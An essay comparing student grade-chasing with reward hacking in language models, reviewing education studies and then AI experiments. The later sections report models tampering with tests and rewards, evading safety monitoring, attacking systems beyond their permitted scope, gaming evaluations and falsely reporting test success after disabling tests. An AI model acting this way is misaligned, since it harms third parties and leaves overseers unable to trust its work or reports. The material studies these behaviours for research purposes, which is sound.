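A company that develops a language model chooses what to train it on, much as a school chooses what to teach. The model's exams are public benchmarks, and the company publishes the results when it releases the model. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, tried to explain why models scored so well on difficult evaluations but made basic mistakes in ordinary use. One possible explanation, he said, was that researchers want good results at release and therefore design RL training with the evaluations in mind.

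Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at programming contests. Another student who practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well may have the better career.

If he is right, this supports comparing the school with the laboratory, rather than the student with the model. The contest student hasn't cheated, and a model could also solve every training problem honestly and still get a benchmark score that exaggerates its general ability, because its developers had taught the 20 tested topics first. Sutskever offered this as a possible explanation and gave no measurements. An outside researcher could test it the way Koretz and colleagues tested their district, by giving models a new benchmark that covers the same skills but that no developer had prepared for.

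The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 essay in The Korea Times, that laboratories use RL to optimise narrow measures, such as users' approval, time spent with a product, completed tasks and benchmark scores. In his view, this may be why models cheat on evaluations, flatter users, hide what they are doing and give wrong answers with confidence. His criticism applies to the model as well as the laboratory, because the laboratory chooses the measure but the model learns the bad behaviour.

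Acemoglu's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its permitted scope, but justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This resembles the cheating that Carrell and colleagues found among struggling students with dishonest classmates. However, we can't establish from an agent's written reasoning that training on narrow measures caused the behaviour, since models also learn such excuses from human writing. Acemoglu says it is impossible to know for sure whether each new measure distorts a model's performance elsewhere.

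He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and applications restricted to a single field, such as legal work, with measures designed for it. Restricting applications in this way is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. But a laboratory that trains one model for coding and then for law changes the same weights both times, so the work isn't separated as it would be between two teachers. The advice would therefore work best if each field had its own model, or at least its own copy of the model. Even then, a narrow task can be easy to game, as with the Countdown puzzles.

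## Whether grade-chasing lasts and what undoes it

Pupils eventually leave the school that taught them to the test, and many take jobs where nobody gives marks. If they chased grades only because a marking scheme made it worthwhile, they should stop once the scheme is gone, whereas a lasting habit would continue in their jobs.

Paul Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which funds start-ups and advises their founders. In *The Lesson to Unlearn* (2019), he argues that most ambitious graduates have a habit of meeting any challenge by looking for the trick. He thinks the habit comes from years of taking exams, nearly all of which he considers easy to game. In his example, a student revising medieval history does better by memorising the lecturer's three causes of the Schism of 1378 than by reading good books about the period.

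He noticed this in young founders who asked him how to make investors want to invest. He told them to be a good investment, which meant making a product people wanted. They agreed dutifully, but still asked him to introduce them to someone influential and wanted to launch on a Tuesday because launches supposedly get the most attention then. Some took years to accept his advice.

School may not be the reason these founders looked for tricks. Most had never raised money before, and beginners tend to ask for tricks. Graham also accepts that people in large parts of the world do win by gaming tests, so it was reasonable for founders to guess that investors could be gamed too. Like the studies of students' cheating, his account lacks a comparison group of people who grew up without grades.

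Paul Graham hopes that people can shake off the habit of chasing grades once they know its name. This might work if school has left them with a false belief about how to succeed, which they can correct when they learn it is wrong. But the startup founders he advised kept asking about tricks, such as launching on a Tuesday, even after he told them to make a good product.

### The student or the lesson

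Teaching software provides better evidence than a founder's questions, because it records what the same student does in many lessons. Cognitive Tutor Algebra, for example, takes students through problems step by step and offers hints, the last of which gives the answer. A student can get through a lesson by clicking straight to the last hint, or by trying numbers until the program accepts one. Researchers call this gaming the system, which *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* defines as trying to progress through a learning activity without learning.

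Ryan Baker (2007), in *Is Gaming the System State-or-Trait?*, used software trained to recognise gaming and found that the lesson a student was working on predicted gaming better than who the student was. This is evidence against gaming being a general habit, which would lead the same students to game in every lesson.

To find out what made the difference, Baker and his colleagues described a set of lessons by 79 features and used factor analysis to group features that tended to occur together, according to his retrospective *Gaming the System*. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* reports that students gamed more in lessons that were abstract, ambiguous and unclearly presented. Lesson features explained 56% of the variation in gaming, over five times as much as differences between students had explained in any earlier study.

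That figure should be read with caution. There were only 22 lessons, so some of the 79 features could have matched the pattern of gaming by chance, though grouping the features reduces this risk. The comparison with earlier studies is also uneven, because a questionnaire about students' attitudes may miss much of what leads them to game the system. Some apparent gaming may also be useful, as when a student goes straight to the answer and then works out how to get there.

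Muldner and colleagues (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Analysis of Students' Gaming Behaviors in an Intelligent Tutoring System*. In college physics classes, knowing the student predicted gaming better than knowing the problem, and the same was true in data from an algebra tutor. The two results may be compatible, because gaming could vary a good deal between lessons but little between the problems within a lesson.

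A randomised trial by Botelho, Chan and colleagues, *State vs. Trait*, gives some support to the idea that the setting matters. It compared gaming under two versions of a set of mathematics tasks and found that the factors related to gaming differed between them. The researchers take this as a sign that context is part of the cause.

Even if gaming depended far more on the lesson than on the student, students could still have a lasting disposition to game. For most students, being stuck on something confusing may be one of the triggers. A student who games three lessons out of twenty may do so because only those three were confusing, and may game confusing lessons again next year.

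In *Changes in Self-Reported Academic Cheating Across the Transition From Middle School to High School*, Anderman and Midgley (2004) asked the same pupils about cheating in mathematics before and after they changed schools. Reported cheating tended to rise among pupils whose new classroom put less stress on mastering the subject, and to fall among those whose new classroom put more stress on it. Challenge Success, a nonprofit that works with schools, cites the study for a link between cheating and schools that pupils see as focused on grades and test scores.

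The student comparison predicts this, since the habit weakened when the surroundings stopped encouraging it. However, the researchers relied on pupils to describe their own classrooms, and a pupil who has begun to cheat may be more inclined to say that her teacher cares only about marks. Changing schools also brings new classmates, harder work and different supervision, any of which could affect how much a pupil cheats.

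### From the classroom to the workplace

Graham's claim is about what happens after school. Several studies have found that people who cheat in school are more likely to break rules at work. In *An Examination of the Relationship Between Academic Dishonesty and Workplace Dishonesty*, Nonis and Swift (2001) surveyed 1,051 business students and found that those who cheated more often in class also reported more dishonesty at work.

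For *Does Academic Dishonesty Relate to Unethical Behavior in Professional Practice?*, Harding, Carpenter and colleagues (2004) chose engineering students who knew both college and the workplace well, because they spent about six months of each year in full-time professional work. Students who had cheated more in high school were more likely to decide to cheat in college and to violate rules at work. The students also described similar temptations and similar reasons for hesitating in both settings.

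As with the military academies, some people may have been more dishonest all along, and this alone could produce a strong link between cheating at school and breaking rules at work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are prone to dishonesty from the start. Of these, 80% cheat at school and 60% later break rules at work. Among the other 800, 10% cheat at school and 10% later break rules at work. Within each group, cheating at school doesn't affect later behavior.

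| Conduct at school | Number of students | Number who break rules at work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 240 (160 prone, 80 not) | 104 (96 prone, 8 not) | 43% |
| Didn't cheat | 760 (40 prone, 720 not) | 96 (24 prone, 72 not) | 13% |

In this example, school cheaters are more than three times as likely to break rules at work, although school didn't teach them to. If the school had prevented all cheating, 200 of the 1,000 students would still have broken rules at work. A survey that recorded only cheating at school and rule-breaking at work couldn't distinguish this example from one in which cheating at school had become a habit.

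Both studies also rely on self-reports, which may exaggerate the link, as they may in the academy survey. Harding and colleagues asked about cheating in high school, which at least came before the job, though not necessarily before the trait.

Researchers can test whether people differ in general honesty by giving them a chance to cheat that has nothing to do with marks. Cohn and Maréchal (2018), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, paid pupils according to coin tosses that only the pupils could see. Those who seemed to cheat for money were also more likely to disrupt lessons, skip homework and miss school. Missing school rarely improves a grade, so grade-chasing is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

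Hanna and Wang (2017) used a similar method in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*. They asked university students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for higher numbers. Honest totals would average 147 (42 rolls at 3.5 each), so the researchers could spot suspiciously high totals but not which rolls were false. Students with higher totals were more likely to want a government job. In a separate group of government nurses, those with higher totals were improperly absent from work more often, which suggests that cheating on the dice task is related to behavior outside the experiment.

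The students hadn't yet started the jobs they wanted, so those jobs can't have made them dishonest. Their wish for public office also doesn't show what school had done to them. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort and colleagues, 2019) found instead that in Denmark, where corruption is rare, the more honest students preferred public jobs. People may choose settings that suit the way they already behave, which would also link conduct at school to conduct at work.

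To show that school creates the habit, researchers would have to randomly vary how easy or rewarding it is for students to cheat, then follow them all into a setting where the same rules apply to everyone. The surveys didn't do this. They make it likely that dishonesty is fairly consistent across settings, but we can't tell from them how much of it school caused.

### Taking away the opportunity

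A school can try to reduce cheating without knowing what causes it. Murdock and Anderman's *Toward an Integrated Model of Academic Dishonesty* organises the research around three questions a student faces when deciding whether to cheat, which are what her purpose is, whether she can do the task, and what the consequences of cheating would be. Schools usually act on the consequences, by making cheating harder or more likely to be punished.

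In *Catching Cheating Students*, Lin and Levitt (2020) tested this at a leading American university. Like the researchers in Mexico, they looked for suspiciously similar answers, here among students who sat next to each other in a science course. At least 10% of the class appeared to have copied. When the university assigned seats at random and increased supervision for a later exam, the copying almost vanished.

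Because seating and supervision changed together, we can't tell from the study which did more. The study also provides little evidence about the students' wish to copy. Random seating separates a student from the friend she planned to copy from, but she may try to sit near a friend again in the next course. Indonesia's computerised exams raised the same difficulty on a national scale.

Limiting students' opportunities to game a system may help learning more when it also leaves them with something useful to do. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* reports that delaying hints and feedback may have improved the results of students who gamed a mathematics program. Adding game-like features helped less reliably. One design helped students whether or not they tended to game the system, while another harmed those who did.

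### A take-home exam at Brown

Roberto Serrano's advanced course in mathematical economics at Brown University, ECON 1170, shows how much difference supervision can make now that students have capable language models at home. After a gunman killed two people and injured nine on campus in December 2025, Serrano decided that students shouldn't have to sit his next midterm in a classroom. He made the exam harder than usual and let students take it at home with practically unlimited time, but without books or notes.

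The course had also grown to 86 students from a previous maximum of 30, probably because of the take-home exams, according to Pascual (2026) in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*. The average score in this class was 96, whereas Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80.

One of the problems had a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT and many of the students gave a convoluted argument by contradiction, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026). Serrano also found identical exams from students who often studied with each other, so some may have worked together, with or without a chatbot.

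He told the class that the final would be in person and that the midterm would count only if the two sets of grades looked alike.

| | Take-home midterm | Supervised final |
|---|---|---|
| Students who took it | 86 | 59 |
| Average score out of 100 | 96 | 48 |
| Perfect scores | 40 | 0 |

Of the 27 students who didn't take the final, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. Gioino says all 27 dropped the course. According to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*, which draws on Inside Higher Ed, 18 dropped it and nine skipped the exam.

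Their departure doesn't explain the fall in the average. Even if all 27 had scored 100 on the midterm, the 59 who stayed would still have averaged about 94 on it, and those 59 then averaged 48. If the 27 left because they couldn't do the work unaided, their staying would have lowered the average further.

A low score on the final doesn't prove that a student cheated on the midterm. The final had a three-hour limit, and students may have found it stressful to sit an exam in a classroom so soon after the shooting. Such a large class probably contained more students who would have struggled in any year. The best evidence against these explanations is a midterm question that Serrano reused on the final. Students had done very well on it at home, but IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Choose to Become Idiots'* reports that they averaged 10% on it in the final.

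Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight* that one student scored 95 both times, so the exam wasn't impossible. Serrano estimates from the overall results that at least 50 students cheated. Brown was still looking into the matter in July.

The case is better evidence about the opportunity to cheat than about the habit. Nobody tested whether the students who had cheated would do so again, and the switch to a supervised exam gave them no chance to. People inclined to cheat can also look for courses that make it easy and leave when that changes, so if the take-home format attracted many of these students, the class was a poor sample of Brown's students.

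Serrano and the university disagree about whether the cheating was impulsive. Love Wallace, the associate dean who reviews allegations of cheating, told The Brown Daily Herald that students generally make a split-second decision under immense pressure. Serrano finds this implausible for an exam with no time pressure. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy, because help with workload or anxiety might prevent a panicked decision but would do less to prevent a planned one.

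Some of his colleagues had noticed similar problems with homework. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson saw perfect homework alongside poor test results and reduced how much homework counted, much as Kleinberg and Raghavan's model implies he should. Another economist, Sylvia Kuo, already graded homework on effort, but she still received odd answers that used terms she hadn't taught and looked AI-generated. Correct answers would have gained her students few marks, so they may have been trying to save time, which a teacher can't prevent by changing what the marks reward.

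### Explaining the rules and removing the marks

Some students break rules they don't understand. In *Rational Ignorance in Education* (2012), Dee and Jacob tested a short online plagiarism tutorial at a selective American college. They randomly chose which students had to complete it, then checked more than 1,200 papers with detection software. The tutorial substantially reduced plagiarism, especially among students with lower admission-test scores, who had plagiarised most.

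A follow-up survey suggested that students had learned what counts as plagiarism and hadn't become more afraid of getting caught. That knowledge, unlike a supervisor, can go with a student to her next course. But a student who stopped plagiarizing because someone explained the rules probably wasn't very determined to break them. Serrano's students, by contrast, had signed an academic integrity pledge and were taking a closed-book exam, so they could hardly have thought that copying a proof from ChatGPT was allowed.

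Schools can also take away part of the reward. Several American medical schools have replaced letter grades with pass/fail in the first two years. *A Change to Pass/Fail Grading in the First Two Years at One Medical School Results in Improved Psychological Well-Being* (Bloodgood et al., 2009) compares classes before and after the University of Virginia made this switch. Students felt better under pass/fail and did about as well in their courses and on the national licensing exams.

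So these students didn't need letter grades to keep studying. That fits Graham's hope that people can learn without them, but medical students are unusually committed, and they still had to pass. Hospitals also used scores from Step 1, the first licensing exam, to choose new doctors for specialist training, so a student who wanted a competitive specialty had good reason to study for the exam regardless of her course grades.

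In January 2022 Step 1 became pass/fail as well. Step 2, a later exam in the series, kept its numerical scores, so applicants had reason to move their effort there. Medical schools are therefore a weak test of whether grade-chasing fades when rewards stop, because the reward largely moved from one exam to another and the studies of course grading measured well-being and performance rather than cheating. Even if every score disappeared, the habit might return when a student first takes a job with a sales target, as extinguished behaviour can in new surroundings.

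### Honour codes and the word "cheater"

An honour code is meant to change what cheating means to a student, while leaving the marks and the opportunity to cheat in place. The student promises not to cheat, and the university shows that it trusts her, often by leaving exams unsupervised. McCabe and Treviño (1993), in *Academic Dishonesty*, surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges and found that those at colleges with honour codes reported less cheating. But the colleges also differed in other ways, and students who dislike cheating may prefer colleges that are strict about it.

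*Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2015) avoids that problem by using an experiment, with online exams for 632 students in India and a separate online task for 2,378 participants. An honour code reduced cheating only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. A stern warning about the consequences cut cheating by about half. The honour codes were brief on-screen statements without the shared traditions of a campus, so the result is evidence only against relying on the pledge alone.

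Recent events at Stanford also suggest that a pledge can be weak. The Decoder's *A Stanford student reflects on his ChatGPT class* summarises an essay by Theo Baker, who graduated in 2026. Baker describes classmates who had ChatGPT open in the next browser tab as they signed statements that they hadn't used it. In a survey of 849 computer science majors, 49% said they would rather cheat on an exam than fail, though the share who do cheat could be higher or lower.

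Stanford had banned supervised exams for over a century as a sign of trust in its students, but brought them back in April 2026. According to Svrluga, Stanford now allows supervision, while Princeton requires it. Princeton's exams had been unsupervised for 133 years. In *Pumpkin Eaters*, Wilkins (2026) attributes Princeton's change to a surge of cheating with AI.

This doesn't show that students at either university had become less honest. In 1990, a student who wanted to cheat on an unsupervised exam needed notes that covered the question or a friend who knew the answer, while in 2026 a phone is enough. The codes may always have worked partly because cheating was inconvenient. If so, their long survival is weaker evidence of a change in students' character than it seemed.

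Wording might affect behaviour where a general promise doesn't. In *When Cheating Would Make You a Cheater*, Bryan, Adams and Monin (2013) asked some people not to cheat and others not to be a cheater. In the online version, participants tossed a coin ten times and self-reported the results, earning a dollar for each head. People who had read "cheating" claimed more heads than chance would explain, while those who had read "cheater" showed no sign of cheating. The researchers suggest that people want to see themselves as honest, and that the noun turns a small lie into a fact about who they are.

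There is some reason to be cautious about such a large effect from one word. Bryan and other colleagues had earlier reported that asking people about being "a voter" instead of about voting raised turnout. Gerber and colleagues (2016) found no such effect in a larger experiment, reported in *A Field Experiment Suggests That Subtle Linguistic Cues Might Not Affect Voter Behavior*. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argued in *Replicator Degrees of Freedom Allow Publication of Misleading Failures to Replicate* that this conclusion depended on how Gerber's team had analysed the data. The dispute over voting doesn't refute the cheating result, but the voting and cheating results depend on the same idea about nouns and self-image.

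The coin tosses also took place on a single occasion, with a few dollars at stake. A student who hears the same request before every exam may stop noticing it, and one who has already cheated several times may no longer think the word threatens her view of herself. To find out whether the wording changes students' disposition to cheat, an experimenter would have to use it in one course, leave it out of the next, and count the cheating in both.

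## How reward hacking forms in language models and where it appears

Researchers can save a language model's weights, train copies of it in different ways and give every copy the same new tasks. This comes close to putting the same student through two schools, one that rewards copying and one that doesn't, and comparing the results, which nobody can do with a real student. Researchers can also calculate, at least in a simple case, how fast rewarding a hack should make it more common.

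### Why a hack spreads slowly and then quickly

Suppose a model can either work honestly on a coding task or tamper with the test, and it tampers with probability p. Tampering always passes, while honest work passes one time in five. Tampering therefore earns an average of D = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 points more than honest work.

RL changes p through its logit, which is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The logit is 0 when p is 50% and about −4.6 when p is 1%. Under the update rule described earlier, each attempt gets a push that depends on how far its score is from the average. Tampering occurs with probability p and beats the average by (1 − p)D. Honest work occurs with probability 1 − p and falls short of the average by pD. The logit responds to these differences in proportion to 1 − p and p respectively, so with a learning rate of 1 it rises at the rate

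$$p(1-p)\cdot(1-p)D + (1-p)p\cdot pD = p(1-p)D$$

At 1% the rate is about 0.008, and at 50% it is 0.2, or 25 times as fast. A rare hack spreads slowly because training can only reward it when the model tries it. The time needed to get from one probability to another is

$$t = \frac{1}{D}\left[\frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p} + 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]_{\text{start}}^{\text{end}}$$

With D at 0.8, this gives the following times, in units of training:

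| Starting probability of tampering | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 31 |
| 1% | 119 | 135 |
| 0.1% | 1,249 | 1,266 |

A team that started at 1% and checked its model after 100 units would find it tampering in only about 4% of attempts. After another 35 units, the model would tamper in half of them. If the starting probability is zero, the rate is zero too, and the model never learns the hack, however much reward the hack would bring.

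Real models choose between far more than two actions, and the same weights affect all of them. Rewarding a mild shortcut can therefore make a more serious one more likely, even if the model has never tried it. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, for example, rewards for lesser cheats led to reward tampering. But the calculation shows why the starting probability matters so much, and RL can't explain where that probability comes from.

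### A few cheats among the examples

To find the source of reward hacking, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their Countdown puzzles using RL with the faulty reward. Only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they could have edited the files at any time.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the RL. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it had sometimes cheated without being asked. The researchers kept every attempt that passed the test, which is common practice, so about 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

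After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but several started within 100 steps of RL. Two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached peak hacking rates of 80–90% during training and hacked in over 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples given to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same RL produced hardly any hacking, so the cheats in the examples evidently caused it.

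Even after seeing the cheats, Llama3.1-8B had a hacking rate near zero, and Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20%. To test whether the smaller models had seen too few cheats, the researchers made sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% cheats. Llama3.2-3B then reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three sets, and did so sooner when the share of cheats was higher. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45–52% with the larger ones. A model that seems immune may therefore only have started with a lower probability of hacking.

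The examples also influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always disabled the check in the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through RL alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. o4-mini's role was a little like that of the dishonest classmates at the military academies.

Some models also stopped solving puzzles they had been able to solve and hacked them instead. This fits the calculation, since D is positive if honest work ever fails.

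Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. They counted a solution as a hack if it only returned the answers to the visible tests. They used another language model to identify these solutions, and its labels showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers.

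Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that were hacks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after RL. Copying answers into code is different from disabling a test file, so the models had apparently learned something broader than a single trick. Khalifa and colleagues describe it as a disposition to exploit proxy rewards.

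In both settings, though, the model could see tests it had to pass. Both comparisons predict that hacking would carry over between such settings, so this result doesn't favor either comparison.

### Reading about cheating

A model can also become more likely to hack without seeing an example of hacking. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which Anthropic published in January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues had a language model write two large collections of documents about a fictional world. In one collection, Claude always tries to do what users want, while in the other it is driven to maximise reward and often hacks. Both discuss rewards and RL in general terms, and neither demonstrates a hack.

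The researchers continued pretraining several models, each on one of the two collections. They then gave the models tasks that slightly encouraged hacking, such as writing a persuasive phone review, where exaggerating the phone's features counted as a hack.

| Model | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
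| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The pattern didn't hold for every model. The second-largest model in the series didn't hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and the smallest didn't hack less after reading that Claude never does. Many of the criteria were also vague enough for an ordinary answer to meet them.

Serious hacking remained very rare. The researchers gave the Haiku models a little RL that rewarded only correct formatting, then gave them programming problems with a flaw in the grading code. The model that had read about a hacking Claude tried to replace the test in 0.09% of attempts, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither collection. More realistic post-training considerably weakened the effects and removed nearly all of the worst behaviour.

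Even a small change of this kind could matter later. In the two-action calculation, raising the starting probability from 0.02% to 0.09% cuts the time to reach 50% from about 6,300 units to about 1,400. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is consistent with this. After ordinary fine-tuning, models showed very little reward-seeking, whichever documents they had been trained on. After a further stage of RL that encouraged hacking, the models trained on documents about a hacking Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

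The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and the models were trained on a very large amount of text about one subject. The larger collection had about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A passing mention of reward hacking in ordinary pretraining data would presumably have much less effect.

These models may be less like students than like an actor who has read notes on a character. A student who chases grades wants marks because of what they bring, but nobody had rewarded the models for hacking. They seem to have behaved as the documents described Claude behaving. The other collection had the opposite effect even though it used words related to reward hacking about as often, so the models were responding to what the documents claimed about Claude and not just to the subject.

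People similarly take their cue from what they hear others like them do. But an actor playing a cheat would probably keep cheating when there is nothing to gain, whereas a student who cheats for grades would probably stop. Once RL begins, it is hard to tell whether a model is imitating a cheat or has learned to want the reward. In Countdown-Code, the model learned the trick from examples, and the reward then determined how often the model used it. A model may start by imitating a cheat and end up with something more like the student's learned desire for grades.

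These experiments complicate the earlier prediction about a model whose training never rewarded a hack. Hacking that comes from documents fits neither comparison well, because it depends on what the model has read.

### Thinking about the grade

A model may also come to pay more attention to grading while it earns its rewards honestly. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a possible case in o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI uses it to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the situation described to the model.

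OpenAI studied part of o3's RL that came before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of attempts in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming more broadly, which includes mentioning graders, also rose on both these tests and hard engineering tasks. In one scenario it rose steadily even though o3's reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

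Successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this stretch of training. The kind of attachment the appetite comparison describes could form under these conditions. But it should also lead the model to hack when it gets a good chance, and OpenAI doesn't report a general rise in misconduct. In one of the scenarios it examined closely, the rate of misconduct started high and ended at about the same level. Like the experiments on Swiss students who expected a grade, the evidence about o3 shows more concern with the grade but not more cheating.

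Some of this reasoning may be harmless. Critics of the concept point out that what counts as outside a scenario depends on what its writer had in mind. It is reasonable for someone sitting an exam to consider what the examiner is looking for, and the same is true of a model given a task with an obvious right answer.

How often a model reasons about being evaluated seems to depend on its incentives. In one scenario, OpenAI told a model that a high score on a quiz would prevent its release, and this reasoning became much more common during training. There was no such increase when OpenAI said that a low score would prevent its release.

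Reasoning about a grader is only indirect evidence that a model's behaviour depends on one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour itself. They used synthetic documents, much as Hu and colleagues did, to teach models conflicting beliefs about what authorities such as the user and the grader wanted. They then checked whose wishes the models followed, and it was increasingly the grader's as RL progressed.

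Metagaming is uncommon in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with its coding product and in about 0.03% of the replies in a sample from ChatGPT. The two figures come from different models, so they can't be compared directly.

### Eighty faulty training tasks

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they let hacks earn reward on a large scale during RL. They took an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy of its weights saved partway through training) and trained it in 80 environments they knew to be hackable. An environment is a task together with its tools and grader, and Anthropic had built these for real training. The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible stand-in for what normal training might have produced if Anthropic hadn't worked hard to prevent and detect hacks.

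Hacker-Opus learned to hack during training, but its misconduct went well beyond the hacks it had practised. In simulated security exercises, it escaped from its closed environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get the answers. It was willing to tamper with its own reward. It gave advice about biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Its written reasoning showed a strong wish to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

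The researchers based some of the simulations on recent real incidents. In one, they told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and wasn't permitted to attack anything outside the exercise. It described an outside organisation's systems as real and attacked them anyway. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered such an attack and decided against it for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus went ahead despite this example, whereas Carrell and colleagues found that students do follow classmates who cheat.

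The original checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations, which is good evidence that the further training caused the attacks. It doesn't show how much the faulty graders contributed, because Hacker-Opus also had much more RL than the checkpoint. To measure that, the researchers would need to compare Hacker-Opus with a copy of the checkpoint trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same tasks.

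When there was no clear grader, or when misconduct wouldn't have raised its score, Hacker-Opus appeared to behave well. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the current episode. When it monitored other attempts for reward hacking, it didn't cover up for copies of itself. It also didn't seem to know about its own tendency to hack. One of the researchers said it is very hard to tell from normal tests of behaviour that anything is wrong with this model.

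The contrast between these settings is what the student comparison predicts. Under the appetite comparison, Hacker-Opus should have gone on hacking without a grader.

However, the settings where the model behaved well often had no test to pass and no answers to steal, as well as no grader, so an appetite would have had nothing to respond to either. The experiment suggested earlier, with a test file that nobody will run, would separate the two explanations better.

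### Break-ins during real evaluations

Hacker-Opus attacked only simulated targets, but Anthropic has examined four incidents in which other Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

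Anthropic found that the models were reckless, continuing with tasks even though this could cause harm, and that they showed biased reasoning by interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't. When the researchers reran parts of its attempt with clearer evidence that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

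Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. We would expect the same from a student who cares whether something is allowed.

The researchers who made Hacker-Opus tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for recent incidents of this sort, but it may not explain everything. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training data and didn't find a single cause. Biased reasoning did occur in RL transcripts, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. RL could still have encouraged the recklessness, or made biased reasoning more likely in situations that the training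 transcripts didn't contain.

In all four incidents, the model kept trying to do the exercise it had been given. A security exercise with a hidden answer is also obviously something that people will grade. The incidents therefore fit the pattern of misconduct where a grader is likely, but they can't test it because they include no comparison cases without a grader.

### Habits in ordinary use

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, couldn't give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score because the model cheated so often in the tests. Yet one blogger who uses the model almost every day for software design can't recall seeing it cheat. Both observations may be accurate, since a conversation about how to design a program has no hidden score and no answers to steal.

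The blogger explains the difference by separating reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward. One can tell them apart by informing the model that its grader rewards something else. If the model pursues reward flexibly, it will change its behaviour, whereas a reflex will stay the same.

Many models' stock phrases are probably reflexes. A language model that graded answers during training may have given higher scores to answers that used them, although outsiders can't check this. After a user says she dislikes a phrase, a model can explain well why it doesn't work on her and then use it again. A model that was trying to please her, or a grader who stood in for her, would drop the phrase.

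On this account, reflexes carry over into ordinary use, while the pursuit of reward is mostly limited to tasks that look graded. The blogger compares this to leaving school for a job. Someone who used to work out how examiners gave marks doesn't look for a secret marking scheme in a manager's requests, but would use the old methods again in another exam. Graham, by contrast, thought young founders took their exam habits to work.

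Critics reply that models hack fairly regularly in everyday programming too. One user asked a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and came back hours later to a message reporting success. The model had disabled 15 tests as impossible and written the expected answers into the code for 10 others.

This user suspects that long runs without supervision matter more than whether a task looks graded. His example can't settle the question, because a count of passing tests is itself a score. An experiment would have to vary the length of the run and the presence of a score separately. The blogger has informally compared tasks with and without a score to raise. Models given a score found ways to satisfy it that missed the point, but they produced something closer to what the blogger wanted when they were given the same criteria as guidance and asked to use their judgement.

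Other critics cite evidence, such as that of Højmark and colleagues, that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The blogger accepts this evidence but disputes that it describes models in every setting. Another objection is that companies probably also train models on realistic requests, with graders that follow detailed criteria. If so, models may behave well in ordinary use partly because such behaviour earned reward in training, which would make it less surprising.

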